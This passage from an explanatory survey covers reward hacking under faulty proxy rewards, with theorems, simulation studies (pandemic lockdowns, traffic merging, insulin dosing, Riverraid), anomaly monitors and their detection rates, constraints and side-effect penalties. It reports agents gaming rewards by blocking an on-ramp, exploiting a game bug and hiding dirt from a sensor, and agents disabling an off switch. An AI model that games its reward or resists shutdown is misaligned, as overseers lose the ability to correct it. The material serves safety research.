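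These conditions are easier to apply than compactness because a designer can ask directly whether they hold. In the recommender, the stronger condition holds if utility is already above 17.3, the most that any three attributes can provide, and an unnamed attribute is above zero. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the system in the table started with a utility of 16 and still ended up lower.

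Both theorems describe the end of a long process, but real training may stop well before then. In the table, designers who stopped at the second row would get the best possible result from a faulty proxy. But they couldn't tell when to stop from the proxy reward alone, because it rises smoothly both before and after that point. Neth points out that stopping in time requires another way to tell whether things are getting better or worse, and that the effects of optimisation may be delayed or hard to separate from those of other causes.

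### Holding attributes still and updating the reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine several remedies. One is to require the agent to leave every unnamed attribute unchanged. If the proxy matches the person's utility when those attributes stay at their present values, every gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. However, the agent can then use only spare capacity. Starting from the first row of the table, it could not improve anything, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units. The requirement is also hard to enforce when nobody has a list of the unnamed attributes.

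Another remedy is to let the person replace the reward or switch the agent off at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing. The agent could destroy a great deal of some unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in reward before the first check, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning it lowers unnamed attributes only as far as it must to raise the named ones.

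With an efficient agent, the person should name the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, which is the extra utility from a small increase in an attribute divided by the extra cost. In the recommender, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s), so the scarcest attributes are the most sensitive. At the start of the table, ad revenue and engagement quality have a sensitivity of 1/2, compared with 1/14 for the others. The person should therefore name those two first, and close enough to the starting point, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. The person must then keep checking and choose new attributes when the order changes. The checks must be frequent relative to how fast the agent changes the world, and the agent must not prevent them.

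This method can stall before it reaches the best state, because no safe choice remains once the top J + 1 attributes are equally sensitive. Combining it with the first method solves that problem. At each round the person names the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent trades one against the other while holding the rest fixed. In the recommender, the first round would move ad revenue from 1 to 5 and diversity from 7 to 5, and the second would do the same for engagement quality and well-being, bringing utility to 20.

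The proof that this method always reaches the best state assumes that returns diminish smoothly. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute at some stage, as well as its effect on true utility, and that someone who could do so would have little need for a proxy. This is a strong objection to using the method as a step-by-step procedure, but the result still supports reviewing rewards as circumstances change. In the table, the two attributes worth rewarding at the start were the wrong ones to keep rewarding after the second row.

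Holmstrom and Milgrom found remedies that leave the measured reward in place. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with an important but unmeasurable task, or split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker with stronger incentives and the rest to another with weaker ones. Both weaken the competition between tasks that makes the measured reward harmful.

### When a proxy can never be hacked

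Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however the agent improves on it. Write V(π) for the average return of a policy π. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

V_proxy(π) < V_proxy(π′) and V_true(π) > V_true(π′)

Moving from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. If no pair of available policies has this property, the rewards are unhackable.

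Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it, with nothing in between. The kitchen is worth only 1, so it can cancel a difference in the other two rooms but can't reverse it.

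This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. A robot that always cleans only the attic has a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. One that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, has a lower proxy score of 0.9 but a higher true score of 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is a general problem. Their theorem covers tasks with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward at each step depends only on what happens at that step and the policy depends only on the current situation. The set of available policies must include some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. This condition holds for the set of all policies, the set of policies that come close to the maximum return, and the set of policies that are nearly deterministic. A proxy is then unhackable only if it ranks all the available policies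 as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every available policy the same return.

Average return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. If two such sums weigh these frequencies in different proportions, some small change in the policy will raise one and lower the other. A finite list of policies may not include the policies that such a change would produce. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite list, a useful unhackable proxy with a different ranking exists if at least two policies on the list differ in how often they take some action.

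The definition is very strict, as they acknowledge. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if it ranks a robot that solves climate change below one that washes a plate, though no robot is likely to come across that policy while learning to wash dishes. Hackability means only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, and training may never reach it.

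### Reward errors that help training

Some departures from the true reward even speed up learning. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient, a common way of training language models that repeatedly adjusts the probabilities of different outputs to raise the average reward. In the simplest version of their model, the pressure to produce an output more often is

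probability of the output × (its reward − the current average reward)

Training therefore raises the probability of a common output faster than that of a better but rarer one. In one experiment, the best output earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the best output starts with a probability of 0.1% and the mediocre one with 10%, the average reward is about −0.82, and the pressure towards the mediocre output is about 89 times as strong as the pressure towards the best one. As the mediocre output takes over, the average reward approaches 0.8, which leaves the rare best output with only a slight advantage, and training stalls.

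If the mediocre output instead receives a false reward of −1, it no longer gains probability, and the model moves directly to the best output. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. The proof assumes a single prompt, exactly calculated adjustments, and outputs that do not resemble one another, so learning about one does not directly affect the others.

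They found a similar effect in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that satisfied both could lead it to learn both. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Even in the unequal cases, some models learned quickly from partial rewards and failed without them, so the starting probability of satisfying each constraint is only a rough guide to which reward will work.

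The false reward of −1 is hackable by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. It ranks a policy that always gives the mediocre output below one that gives the best output a tenth of the time and bad outputs otherwise, although the first policy's true average reward is 0.8 and the second's is −0.8. The false reward can be hackable and still help training because Skalse and colleagues considered every pair of policies, while Shang and colleagues followed one training method from a particular starting policy. It helps because the proxy and the true reward agree on the best output, and training reaches that output sooner. In the recommender, the proxy's best state has no diversity or well-being, so faster training would only make the system lose them sooner.

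## Simulation experiments with deliberately faulty rewards

The theorems in the previous section show what could happen to a quantity that a reward leaves out. To find out what agents do in practice, researchers train an agent in a simulator on a faulty proxy reward, then measure its score on a true reward not used in training. The first systematic experiments of this kind used four simulators, including the original version of the lockdown example.

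### The pandemic simulator and its reward

Kompella and colleagues simulated a town of 1,000 people whose hospital has room for 10 critical patients. Adults go to work, children go to school, and people visit shops once a week and a hair salon once a month. The disease spreads when they meet. The agent plays the government, which sees hospital admissions and imperfect test results but not the true number of infections. The table lists each stage's restrictions and penalty.

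| Stage | Largest gathering (high-risk people) | Cut in contacts | Closed | Penalty per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | None | Nothing | 0 |
| 1 | 50 (25) | None | Nothing | 0.013 |
| 2 | 25 (10) | 30% | Schools, hair salons | 0.035 |
| 3 | None allowed | 50% | Schools, hair salons | 0.065 |
| 4 | None allowed | 70% | Schools, hair salons, offices, retail stores | 0.100 |

From stage 1 the government also asks sick people to stay at home, and from stage 2 it tells everyone to wear a mask. Grocery stores never close. The penalties in the last column follow from the reward function:

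R = −0.4 × (critical patients beyond capacity ÷ capacity) − 0.1 × (stage ÷ 4)^1.5 − 0.02 × (stages moved since yesterday)

With 10 beds, each patient beyond capacity lowers the reward by 0.04 a day. A day at stage 4 instead of stage 3 lowers it by 0.035. The agent therefore gains reward by closing every office and retail store in town for a day if that prevents one patient from going a day without a bed.

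The penalties do not match the economic cost of closures. Moving from stage 2 to stage 3 closes no further businesses but adds 0.030 to the daily penalty, almost as much as the last step, which closes offices and retail stores. Kompella and colleagues called this scale arbitrary. If the last step carried a larger penalty based on real economic costs, the agent would close stores less readily.

Kompella and colleagues added the small penalty for changing stage as reward shaping, to discourage frequent changes. It also discourages reopening stores briefly. Dropping from stage 4 to stage 3 for a single day increases the reward by 0.035, but moving down and back up incurs penalties totalling 0.04, so reopening stores for one day would lower the agent's total reward even if nobody caught the disease there.

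After about a million training steps, the agent did better on every measure than the best hand-written policy, which waited for ten infections, jumped to stage 4 for 30 days, then stepped down one stage every ten days. The trained agent paused at stage 2 before reopening schools, which kept a second wave under control. Schools do not appear in the reward function, so the pause reflects an indirect incentive, apparently a useful one. However, the agent also switched back and forth between stages 3 and 4 around day 40, despite the penalty for changes. In a real town, this would have repeatedly opened and closed offices and stores. When Kompella and colleagues let the agent act only once every three days, it still performed well.

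### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, used this simulator and three others. In the traffic simulator, the agent controls a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers, either where an on-ramp joins a highway or where a highway narrows from four lanes to one. In the glucose simulator, it chooses an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river and shoots at enemies.

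The experiments used nine proxy rewards in these simulators, each with one of three kinds of fault. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights. For example, a traffic reward might include commute time and acceleration, which affects carbon emissions, but penalise acceleration too little. An ontological fault uses the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of commute time. A scope fault measures the quantity only in some places or at some times. For instance, a city that monitors speed only on highways may push congestion onto local streets.

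A reward that misweights a quantity still includes it, and so gives it some protection. Ontological faults remove that protection, and scope faults remove it wherever the quantity isn't measured. The categories overlap, however. Pan and colleagues class a pandemic reward that ignores political cost as ontological, but it could equally count as misweighted, with political cost given a weight of zero.

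They trained agents on each proxy and varied the number of parameters in the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. The table shows whether larger networks led to a lower true reward, and whether the drop came with a sudden change in behaviour.

| Simulator | Kind of fault | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weight | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
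| Traffic | Weight | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Scope | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Weight | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Pandemic | Concept | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weight | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
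| Riverraid | Concept | Rewards survival without shooting instead of points | No | No |
| Glucose | Concept | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking: only one of the four misweighted proxies, but three of the four ontological proxies and the single scope proxy. The sample is too small to establish a pattern, but the results fit the idea that a low weight is usually safer than no weight.

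Pan and colleagues also varied capability in three other ways. In the traffic simulator, they let the agent control acceleration more finely, and the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same. In the pandemic simulator, they tested more of the population, which gave the agent better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, they trained the agent for longer on the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, then the true reward fell as the proxy reward continued to rise. The table lists this proxy as harmless because larger networks did no damage, so the count of five depends partly on the measure of capability.

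### Which quantities moved, and why

The clearest case is the on-ramp simulation, where the proxy rewards the average speed of all cars but doesn't include commute time. Agents with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never let them merge.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 cars on the highway travel at 30 metres per second when nobody merges, and that one merging car slows the average to 28. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the average is (20 × 30 + 0) ÷ 21, or 28.6, so the agent gains by stopping it. The proxy works as intended when the ramp is busier. With two cars waiting, stopping both would give an average of only 27.3, so the agent would do better to let them in, provided they slowed the traffic no further.

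The agent keeps the car off the highway as a means of raising the average speed, because merging slows the other traffic. The passengers' long commute is a by-product, since it does not itself raise the average speed. The agent would stop the car even if the passengers were going to be late anyway. The conflict arises because the ramp and the highway share a short stretch of road, so a longer merging lane might remove the conflict without any change to the reward.

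In the pandemic case, the proxy reward includes infections and the severity of the rules but not political cost. The larger networks imposed strict rules earlier than the smaller ones, which kept both intensive care use and the average severity of the rules low. Pan and colleagues considered this politically costly because people may resist harsh rules when they see few signs of disease. Public anger is a by-product of imposing strict rules early to prevent infections.

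The glucose proxy measures the patient's medical risk but leaves out the expected cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further by giving more insulin, which added to the cost as a by-product. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 extra units. The larger networks' treatment cost more overall, even after counting the visits it avoided.

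In Riverraid, one proxy rewards the plane for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward is the game's score. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints, which earn points. The score therefore rose even though the proxy discourages the shooting that normally earns points.

Some agents broke this link by exploiting a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game clock runs. They survived without shooting but reached no checkpoints. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking that exploits a flawed reward from reward hacking that exploits a poorly constrained environment, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The Riverraid bug illustrates this, because programmers could either fix the simulator or reward the plane for moving forward.

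### Why some faults did no harm

A wrong weight matters only if it changes what the agent does. In the earlier store-closure example, any weight between 2 and 3 led to the same number of closed stores. The harmless misweighted proxies may also have led agents to choose roughly the same policies as the right weights would have.

Pan and colleagues tested whether the correlation between the proxy and true rewards could warn of reward hacking. For each network size, they ran the agent 30 times at an early stage of training, and again at the point where it scored highest on the proxy. Proxies that correlated very closely with the true reward did not lead to hacking. But most of the harmful proxies also had a clearly positive correlation with the true reward, even after training, so a positive correlation did not guarantee safety. Only average speed on the on-ramp had a negative correlation with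 its true reward.

A designer can therefore find that a proxy closely matches the intended goal in ordinary behaviour and still get a bad agent. Among ordinary drivers, faster traffic generally means shorter commutes. But almost nobody parks on an on-ramp indefinitely, so records of ordinary driving contain little evidence about how a reward for average speed would score that behaviour.

### Sudden shifts and attempts to detect them

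In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped sharply at some network size as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call these shifts phase transitions. On the on-ramp, for example, cars controlled by a smaller network merged smoothly, while those controlled by a larger one stopped merging altogether, a change that would be hard to predict from the smaller network's behaviour.

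The small networks also had an incentive to block the ramp, since they trained with the same reward on the same road, but they did not find the strategy. Tests on a weak agent can therefore make a faulty reward look safe, and extrapolating from a series of weak agents can also miss the problem.

Pan and colleagues then asked whether a monitor could recognise a bad policy without access to the true reward. They collected 74 trained policies from the traffic and pandemic simulators, and one of the researchers labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases. The monitor compared each policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results. It measured how differently the two would act in the same situations and flagged large differences.

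The monitors' performance varied by task. Pan and colleagues scored each monitor by the chance that it would rate a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. A monitor that averaged the differences over a whole run scored 75% on the traffic proxy with the scope fault but only 60% on the pandemic proxy. Another, which used the gap between the largest and smallest differences, scored 57% and 88% respectively. This may be because the pandemic agents departed from the trusted policy mainly on a few important days, which an average would hide. Every monitor scored below 60% on at least one task, and someone who could not predict the kind of fault would not know which monitor to use. Leaving out the ambiguous policies probably made detection easier than it would be in practice.

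### Later experiments in the same simulators

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, compared each agent's true reward with that of a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They count an agent as reward hacking if it trains on a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the base policy, but the agent then earns less true reward than the base policy. The table gives the median true reward from five training runs, where values closer to zero are better.

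| Simulator | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

In all three simulators, keeping the base policy would have been much better than optimising the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues then penalised the agent for departing from the base policy. With the best version of this penalty, the agent achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in the traffic and glucose simulators, but only about 20% in the pandemic simulator. The researchers used the true reward to choose the strength of the penalty, which a designer could not normally do.

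The penalty usually worked better when it compared the situations that the two policies reached rather than the actions they took. In the glucose simulator, an agent could give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step and still leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range, because the small differences accumulated. This suggests another weakness in the monitors that Pan and colleagues tested, which compared only actions.

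Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, took a more pessimistic approach, training agents to do as well as possible under the worst reward with a given correlation to the proxy. These agents had better worst-case scores than those trained with the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. In a variant, they assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of quantities on a known list. The variant's performance declined when the test added quantities missing from the list, while the general version lost little. A list can help when the weights are wrong, but it offers less protection to a quantity nobody thought to include, such as political cost.

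The pandemic proxy in these later experiments also seems to produce a different kind of lockdown. Pan and colleagues saw early restrictions with a low average stage, whereas the agent in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* kept restrictions high even when infections were low. This may be because the proxy penalises infections themselves, while the original reward penalised only patients beyond the hospital's capacity. In the version of the proxy that Liu and colleagues list, infections have a weight of 10 and the stage has a weight of 0.1. The agent still has a reason to keep stores closed after the danger to the hospital has passed, since any remaining infections are penalised.

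The same work on repairing rewards added a correction to each proxy reward, learned from comparisons between the agent's trajectories and a reference policy's. Agents trained on the corrected rewards beat the reference policy in every simulator. In the glucose simulator, however, much longer training eventually made the patient's results worse again, so the correction had not removed every harmful incentive. The comparisons came from the true reward, with some random noise, and real people might judge less reliably. Other researchers have since used these simulators to test ways of writing a better reward from the start.

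Rakhshandehroo and Coombs (2025) report a more encouraging result from a separate epidemic simulator in *Reward Engineering for Spatial Epidemic Simulations*. They trained an agent to act as one person among 40 others, choosing where to move and how strictly to follow precautions such as wearing a mask. They compared five rewards, the simplest of which gives a point for each step without infection. Agents learned to take strict precautions under all five, including those with no term for precautions. Precautions help the agent stay healthy, and none of the rewards penalises them.

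This indirect incentive was less dependable in a more complicated reward. The most successful of the five rewards puts 70% of its weight on moving away from other people, 20% on precautions and 10% on staying healthy. When Rakhshandehroo and Coombs removed the term for precautions, agents caught the disease significantly sooner. Precautions would still have helped the agent to stay healthy, but it receives the reward for movement at every step, which may have obscured that weaker signal. Rakhshandehroo and Coombs concluded that a designer with a complex reward should include an explicit term for critical behaviour.

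Laidlaw and colleagues also found reward hacking in a language model. They trained it on scores from a small model that predicts which answers people prefer, and used a larger, more reliable model of the same kind as the true reward. Training on the small model's scores with no penalty for straying reduced the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. They did not train on the larger model's scores for comparison because they found that enough training could exploit those too, which means the "true" reward in this experiment was only a better proxy.

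### How far the results depend on the researchers' choices

The researchers chose both the proxy and the true reward in all these experiments, which makes the experiments good at showing causes. If two agents differ only in network size and only one blocks the ramp, size must explain the difference in behaviour, apart from chance variation between training runs. But the experiments cannot show how often designers make such mistakes. Pan and colleagues wrote nine rewards they knew were faulty, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail.

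The choice of true reward also determines what counts as harm. Pan and colleagues treated the cost of diabetes treatment as the true reward, on behalf of a patient who struggles to pay for insulin, and found that an agent trained to reduce health risk was reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two, with cost as the proxy and health as the true reward, so the agent they found to be reward hacking was one trained to save money. Many doctors would presumably prefer the agent trained to reduce health risk. Similarly, locking down while the hospital still has empty beds is sensible foresight unless the true reward includes political cost, in which case it may be reward hacking.

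The change in the quantity left out of the reward does not depend on these labels. The first agent used more insulin whether or not anyone objects to the expense, and passengers on the ramp had longer commutes whatever the true reward was. These changes are the more solid findings about indirect incentives. A designer can also look for them without a complete true reward, by recording a wide range of quantities before and after training.

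Even so, the size of each change depends on how well the simulator represents the world. Kompella and colleagues describe the rate at which shoppers and staff meet in the pandemic simulator's retail stores as their best guess. That guess affects how many infections a closure prevents, and so how readily the agent closes stores. They calibrated the simulator mainly by adjusting how easily people infect each other until simulated deaths peaked after about 30 days, as deaths had in Sweden. Many different contact rates in stores could fit that one figure. Peter Stone, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Sony AI's *The Challenge to Create a Pandemic Simulator* (2021) that the real test of such a policy would be its performance in the real world, where the team could not try it.

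## Simulation experiments with constraints, trade-off curves and side-effect penalties

When an agent damages something its reward leaves out, the designer can add a penalty, guess a weight for it and train again. Researchers have tested several alternatives to this trial and error. The designer can set a hard limit on the damage, or choose from a set of policies that make different trade-offs. These methods don't require a weight in advance, but the designer must still specify what to protect. Other researchers have tried to protect things the designer hasn't specified, either by penalising side effects in general or by having the agent treat the written reward as imperfect evidence of what the designer wants.

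### A limit and its price

In a constrained decision problem, the agent maximises its return while keeping another total, called the cost, at or below a limit. Officials might ask the lockdown agent for the lowest stages that keep hospital overload at or below 5 units, without having to decide how many stages a unit of overload is worth.

A common way to train such an agent is to turn the limit back into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The agent maximises

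return − λ × (cost − limit)

and after each round the training program updates the weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (cost − limit)

If the result is negative, the program sets λ to zero. The multiplier sets the penalty for each unit of the limited quantity, and it rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while the agent is below it. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that an ordinary fixed penalty is the special case in which the step size is zero. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) takes the idea further by giving robots no reward, only a list of limits with automatically adjusted multipliers.

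The earlier example of store closures shows how a limit differs from a fixed penalty per unit. Suppose overload would be 14 units with every store open, and that closing successive tenths of the stores avoids 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, with each closure adding one stage. The agent must close two tenths to meet the limit of 5. If each extra stage is penalised by 1, any penalty per unit of overload between 1/4 and 1/3 leads to the same choice, because the second tenth is then worth closing and the third is not.

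Now suppose a new variant makes closures less effective, so that each tenth closed avoids one fewer unit of overload. With a fixed penalty of 0.3 per unit of overload, the agent closes only one tenth, and overload rises to 10, twice the limit. With a multiplier, the penalty would instead rise above 1/2 and the agent would close three tenths. The limit keeps overload steady by letting closures increase, so officials who also care about stores would need a separate limit or penalty on closures.

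Sometimes no fixed weight meets the limit exactly. Suppose closures become more effective as more stores close, so that successive tenths avoid 2, 3, 4 and 5 units. The town needs three tenths closed to bring overload down to 5. But if the third tenth is worth closing at some weight, so is the fourth, which avoids more overload for the same extra stage. The agent therefore closes either four tenths or none. Ramirez and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple mathematical problem, where a low weight gives a solution that breaks the limit and a high weight gives one that goes further than the limit requires. A multiplier can also have trouble here, because it may swing between too low and too high. On their problem, Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer with an update rule that damped the swings enough.

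### Comfort rules for a building controller

In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) compared limits and penalties in a simulator where one controller runs the heating and ventilation of many different buildings. The official score weights discomfort at 0.6 and energy cost and carbon emissions at 0.2 each. The requirement is that every zone of the building stays within a comfortable temperature range.

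The experiments began with a controller that predicts the temperature five minutes ahead and searches for the best settings instead of learning a policy. The table shows its results with a hard limit on temperature and with penalties of different sizes. The figures are contributions to the score per step, in thousandths, and lower is better.

| Comfort rule | Discomfort, 30 training scenarios | Energy and carbon, same scenarios | Discomfort, 48 new buildings | Energy and carbon, same buildings |
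|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Penalty of 100,000 | 0.16 | 8.34 | 0.59 | 10.47 |
| Penalty of 10,000 | 0.16 | 8.32 | 1.10 | 10.39 |
| Penalty of 3,000 | 1.04 | 8.10 | 44.75 | 8.21 |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 137.5 | 4.64 | 629.0 | 1.89 |

On the training scenarios, a penalty of 10,000 looked slightly better than the limit, but its total score was 3.9% worse on the new buildings and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. This is because removing one more unit of discomfort takes more energy and carbon in some buildings than in others. Economists call this extra amount the shadow price. A penalty works like a limit only when it exceeds the shadow price, and a designer who tunes it on a few buildings can't be sure it will do so elsewhere.

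However, the limit is not always the better choice, because it makes the agent meet a requirement even when doing so sacrifices more than it gains. On the training scenarios, the shadow price was about 0.15 in the units of the score, so at a weight of 0.6 comfort was worth about four times what the agent gave up for it. When Chen and colleagues rescored the same runs with a comfort weight well below 0.15, softer penalties beat the limit by up to 28%.

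A limit also creates an indirect incentive to stay at its edge. Within the comfortable range, the lowest temperature takes the least energy to maintain in winter, so a controller that minimises energy will tend to hold rooms there, even if people work better in the middle of the range.

Chen and colleagues then trained reinforcement learning agents under three comfort rules. The first agent was rewarded with the official score, including its fixed weight on discomfort. The second had a multiplier, and the third had a filter that replaced each action with the nearest one that a model predicted would keep the room comfortable. The table uses the same units as before.

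| Comfort rule | Total loss after 0.4 million steps | After 1.2 million | After 3 million | Discomfort after 3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 49.9 | 48.7 | 47.1 | 21.2 |
| Multiplier | 46.6 | 37.8 | 28.0 | 1.6 |
| Filter | 43.7 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 0.13 |

The agent with the fixed penalty never learned to keep the rooms comfortable, although the penalty was well above the shadow price. Chen and colleagues suspect the signal was too weak, because all the rooms share one reward and a single cold room barely changes it. The multiplier amplified this signal, rising from 1 to 50 in one long run and to 61 in the other. Even so, average discomfort in the final tests was about five times the researchers' limit.

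The filter kept rooms comfortable from the start, but energy use and emissions got worse late in training. Chen and colleagues did not establish why. One possibility is that training credits the agent with the action it chose, while the building responds to the action the filter substituted. The final ranking is tentative because each rule had only two long runs, but the failure of the fixed penalty shows that a weight can be right in theory and still not teach the agent what the designer wants. Raising the weight is also risky, because large penalties can make training less stable and the agent overly cautious (*CSPO*, 2026).

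Limits and penalties also depend on the designer knowing what to restrict. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) rewarded a simulated robot for the number of floor squares that a sensor did not read as dirty. The robot hid dirt under rugs and delivered none of the four pieces to the bin. Osei then added penalties for covering dirt and for still holding a piece at the end. The new robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces.

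In this small world, the penalised events account exactly for the gap between the sensor's count and the number of pieces delivered. A hard cap on these events would therefore guarantee a minimum number of deliveries for any sensor score. But Osei did not test a cap, and the guarantee holds only because the penalty covers every way of fooling the sensor. The robot also trained on examples of proper cleaning. In an earlier version, when training overwrote those examples, the robot's performance fell back towards that of the original robot.

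### Choosing from a trade-off curve

Designers can also postpone the choice of weights until they have seen the outcomes. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. In the first version of the store example, the town can have stage 0 with 14 units of overload, stage 1 with 9, stage 2 with 5, stage 3 with 2 or stage 4 with none. All five options are Pareto-optimal and form a trade-off curve, or Pareto front. Officials may find it easier to choose between these outcomes than to choose a weight for overload. The curve can also include options that would not score best under any fixed weight, such as closing three tenths of the stores when each closure is more effective than the last.

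Multi-objective reinforcement learning produces such sets of policies. Chen and Zilka (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, trained a single neural network that produces different policies depending on the outcomes the user asks for. Each policy sets the strength of closures, quarantine and vaccination, each from 0 to 10, to reduce infections, deaths and economic impact. The table describes the network's policies over 50 days for a population modelled on the United Kingdom, with about 1.5% of people infected at the start.

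| Priority | Interventions | Infections and deaths | Economic impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance health and the economy | Moderate and sustained, below strength 3 | Fall | Moderate |
| Stop infections quickly | Strong at first, easing as infections fall | Fall fastest | Highest |
| Protect the economy | None | Several times higher | None |

The trade-off between infections and economic impact depends on how many people each person meets in a day. When Chen and Zilka doubled that number, controlling the disease had nearly three times the economic impact. With the economic impact held at its original level, infections peaked nearly 16 times as high as before. Officials who chose a policy from the original curve would need to reconsider it for a crowded city.

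What officials can see on the curve depends on how the researchers measured each objective. Chen and Zilka calculated economic impact as

closure strength + 5 × quarantine strength × (infected people ÷ susceptible people)

Vaccination does not appear in this formula, so the agent could have vaccinated people at full strength and reduced infections with no economic impact. Yet the policy for protecting the economy used no vaccination. That policy was not Pareto-optimal, because the network had failed to find a better one. Officials could not tell this from the curve alone.

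Store closures are missing from the curve for a different reason. A single number for closure strength covers schools, workplaces, public events, transport and stay-at-home orders, so a policy that closes shops and one that closes schools can occupy the same point. Chen and Zilka acknowledge that they did not separate these measures or calibrate economic impact against real costs. Showing store closures would require a separate objective, which someone would have to think of including in advance.

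Other epidemic studies differ in how many policies they offer officials. Iannucci and colleagues describe earlier work that used the same type of network to plan reductions in contact during Belgium's first wave of COVID-19. Iannucci and colleagues' own controllers produce only one policy for each setting of the intervention costs, so officials who disagree with those costs would have to rerun the method to get another policy.

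### General penalties on side effects

To protect quantities nobody has named, researchers have tried penalising the agent for changing the world more than it needs to. The usual form is

reward − β × (distance between the current state and a baseline state)

where β is a weight. The designer must decide how to measure the distance and what to use as the baseline.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many options the agent has closed off. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and usually lower the more steps the journey takes. Relative reachability is

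the average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

In one of their gridworlds (simple simulations on a grid), a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing it down wedges it permanently in a corner, while pushing it right takes longer but leaves it movable. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent could reach all ten of the world's states before the push. If pushing the box into the corner puts four states permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.4β, and if pushing it right puts one out of reach, the penalty is 0.1β (ignoring journey times). Agents trained with this penalty took the longer route. A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, failed because neither push was fully reversible, so both received the maximum penalty.

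Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a more general measure called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which it does not pursue but must remain about equally able to achieve. Its reward becomes

R(s, a) − λ × (Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|) ÷ (Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing))

Here λ is a fixed weight, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest return the agent could get on extra goal i after taking action a in state s. If these returns would total 10 after doing nothing, and an action changes them by a total of 3, the penalty is 0.3λ.

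The extra goals need not resemble what the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated 30 at random and found that as few as five could be enough. Wedging a box in a corner interferes with so many possible goals that a random selection will probably include some of them. The full version of AUP, which used a perfect model to look several steps ahead, passed all five of their gridworld tests. An ordinary agent failed three by trapping a crate, bumping into a person and disabling its own off switch.

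The formula penalises gains as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. When Turner and colleagues penalised only losses, the agent disabled the off switch.

### How the baseline creates new incentives

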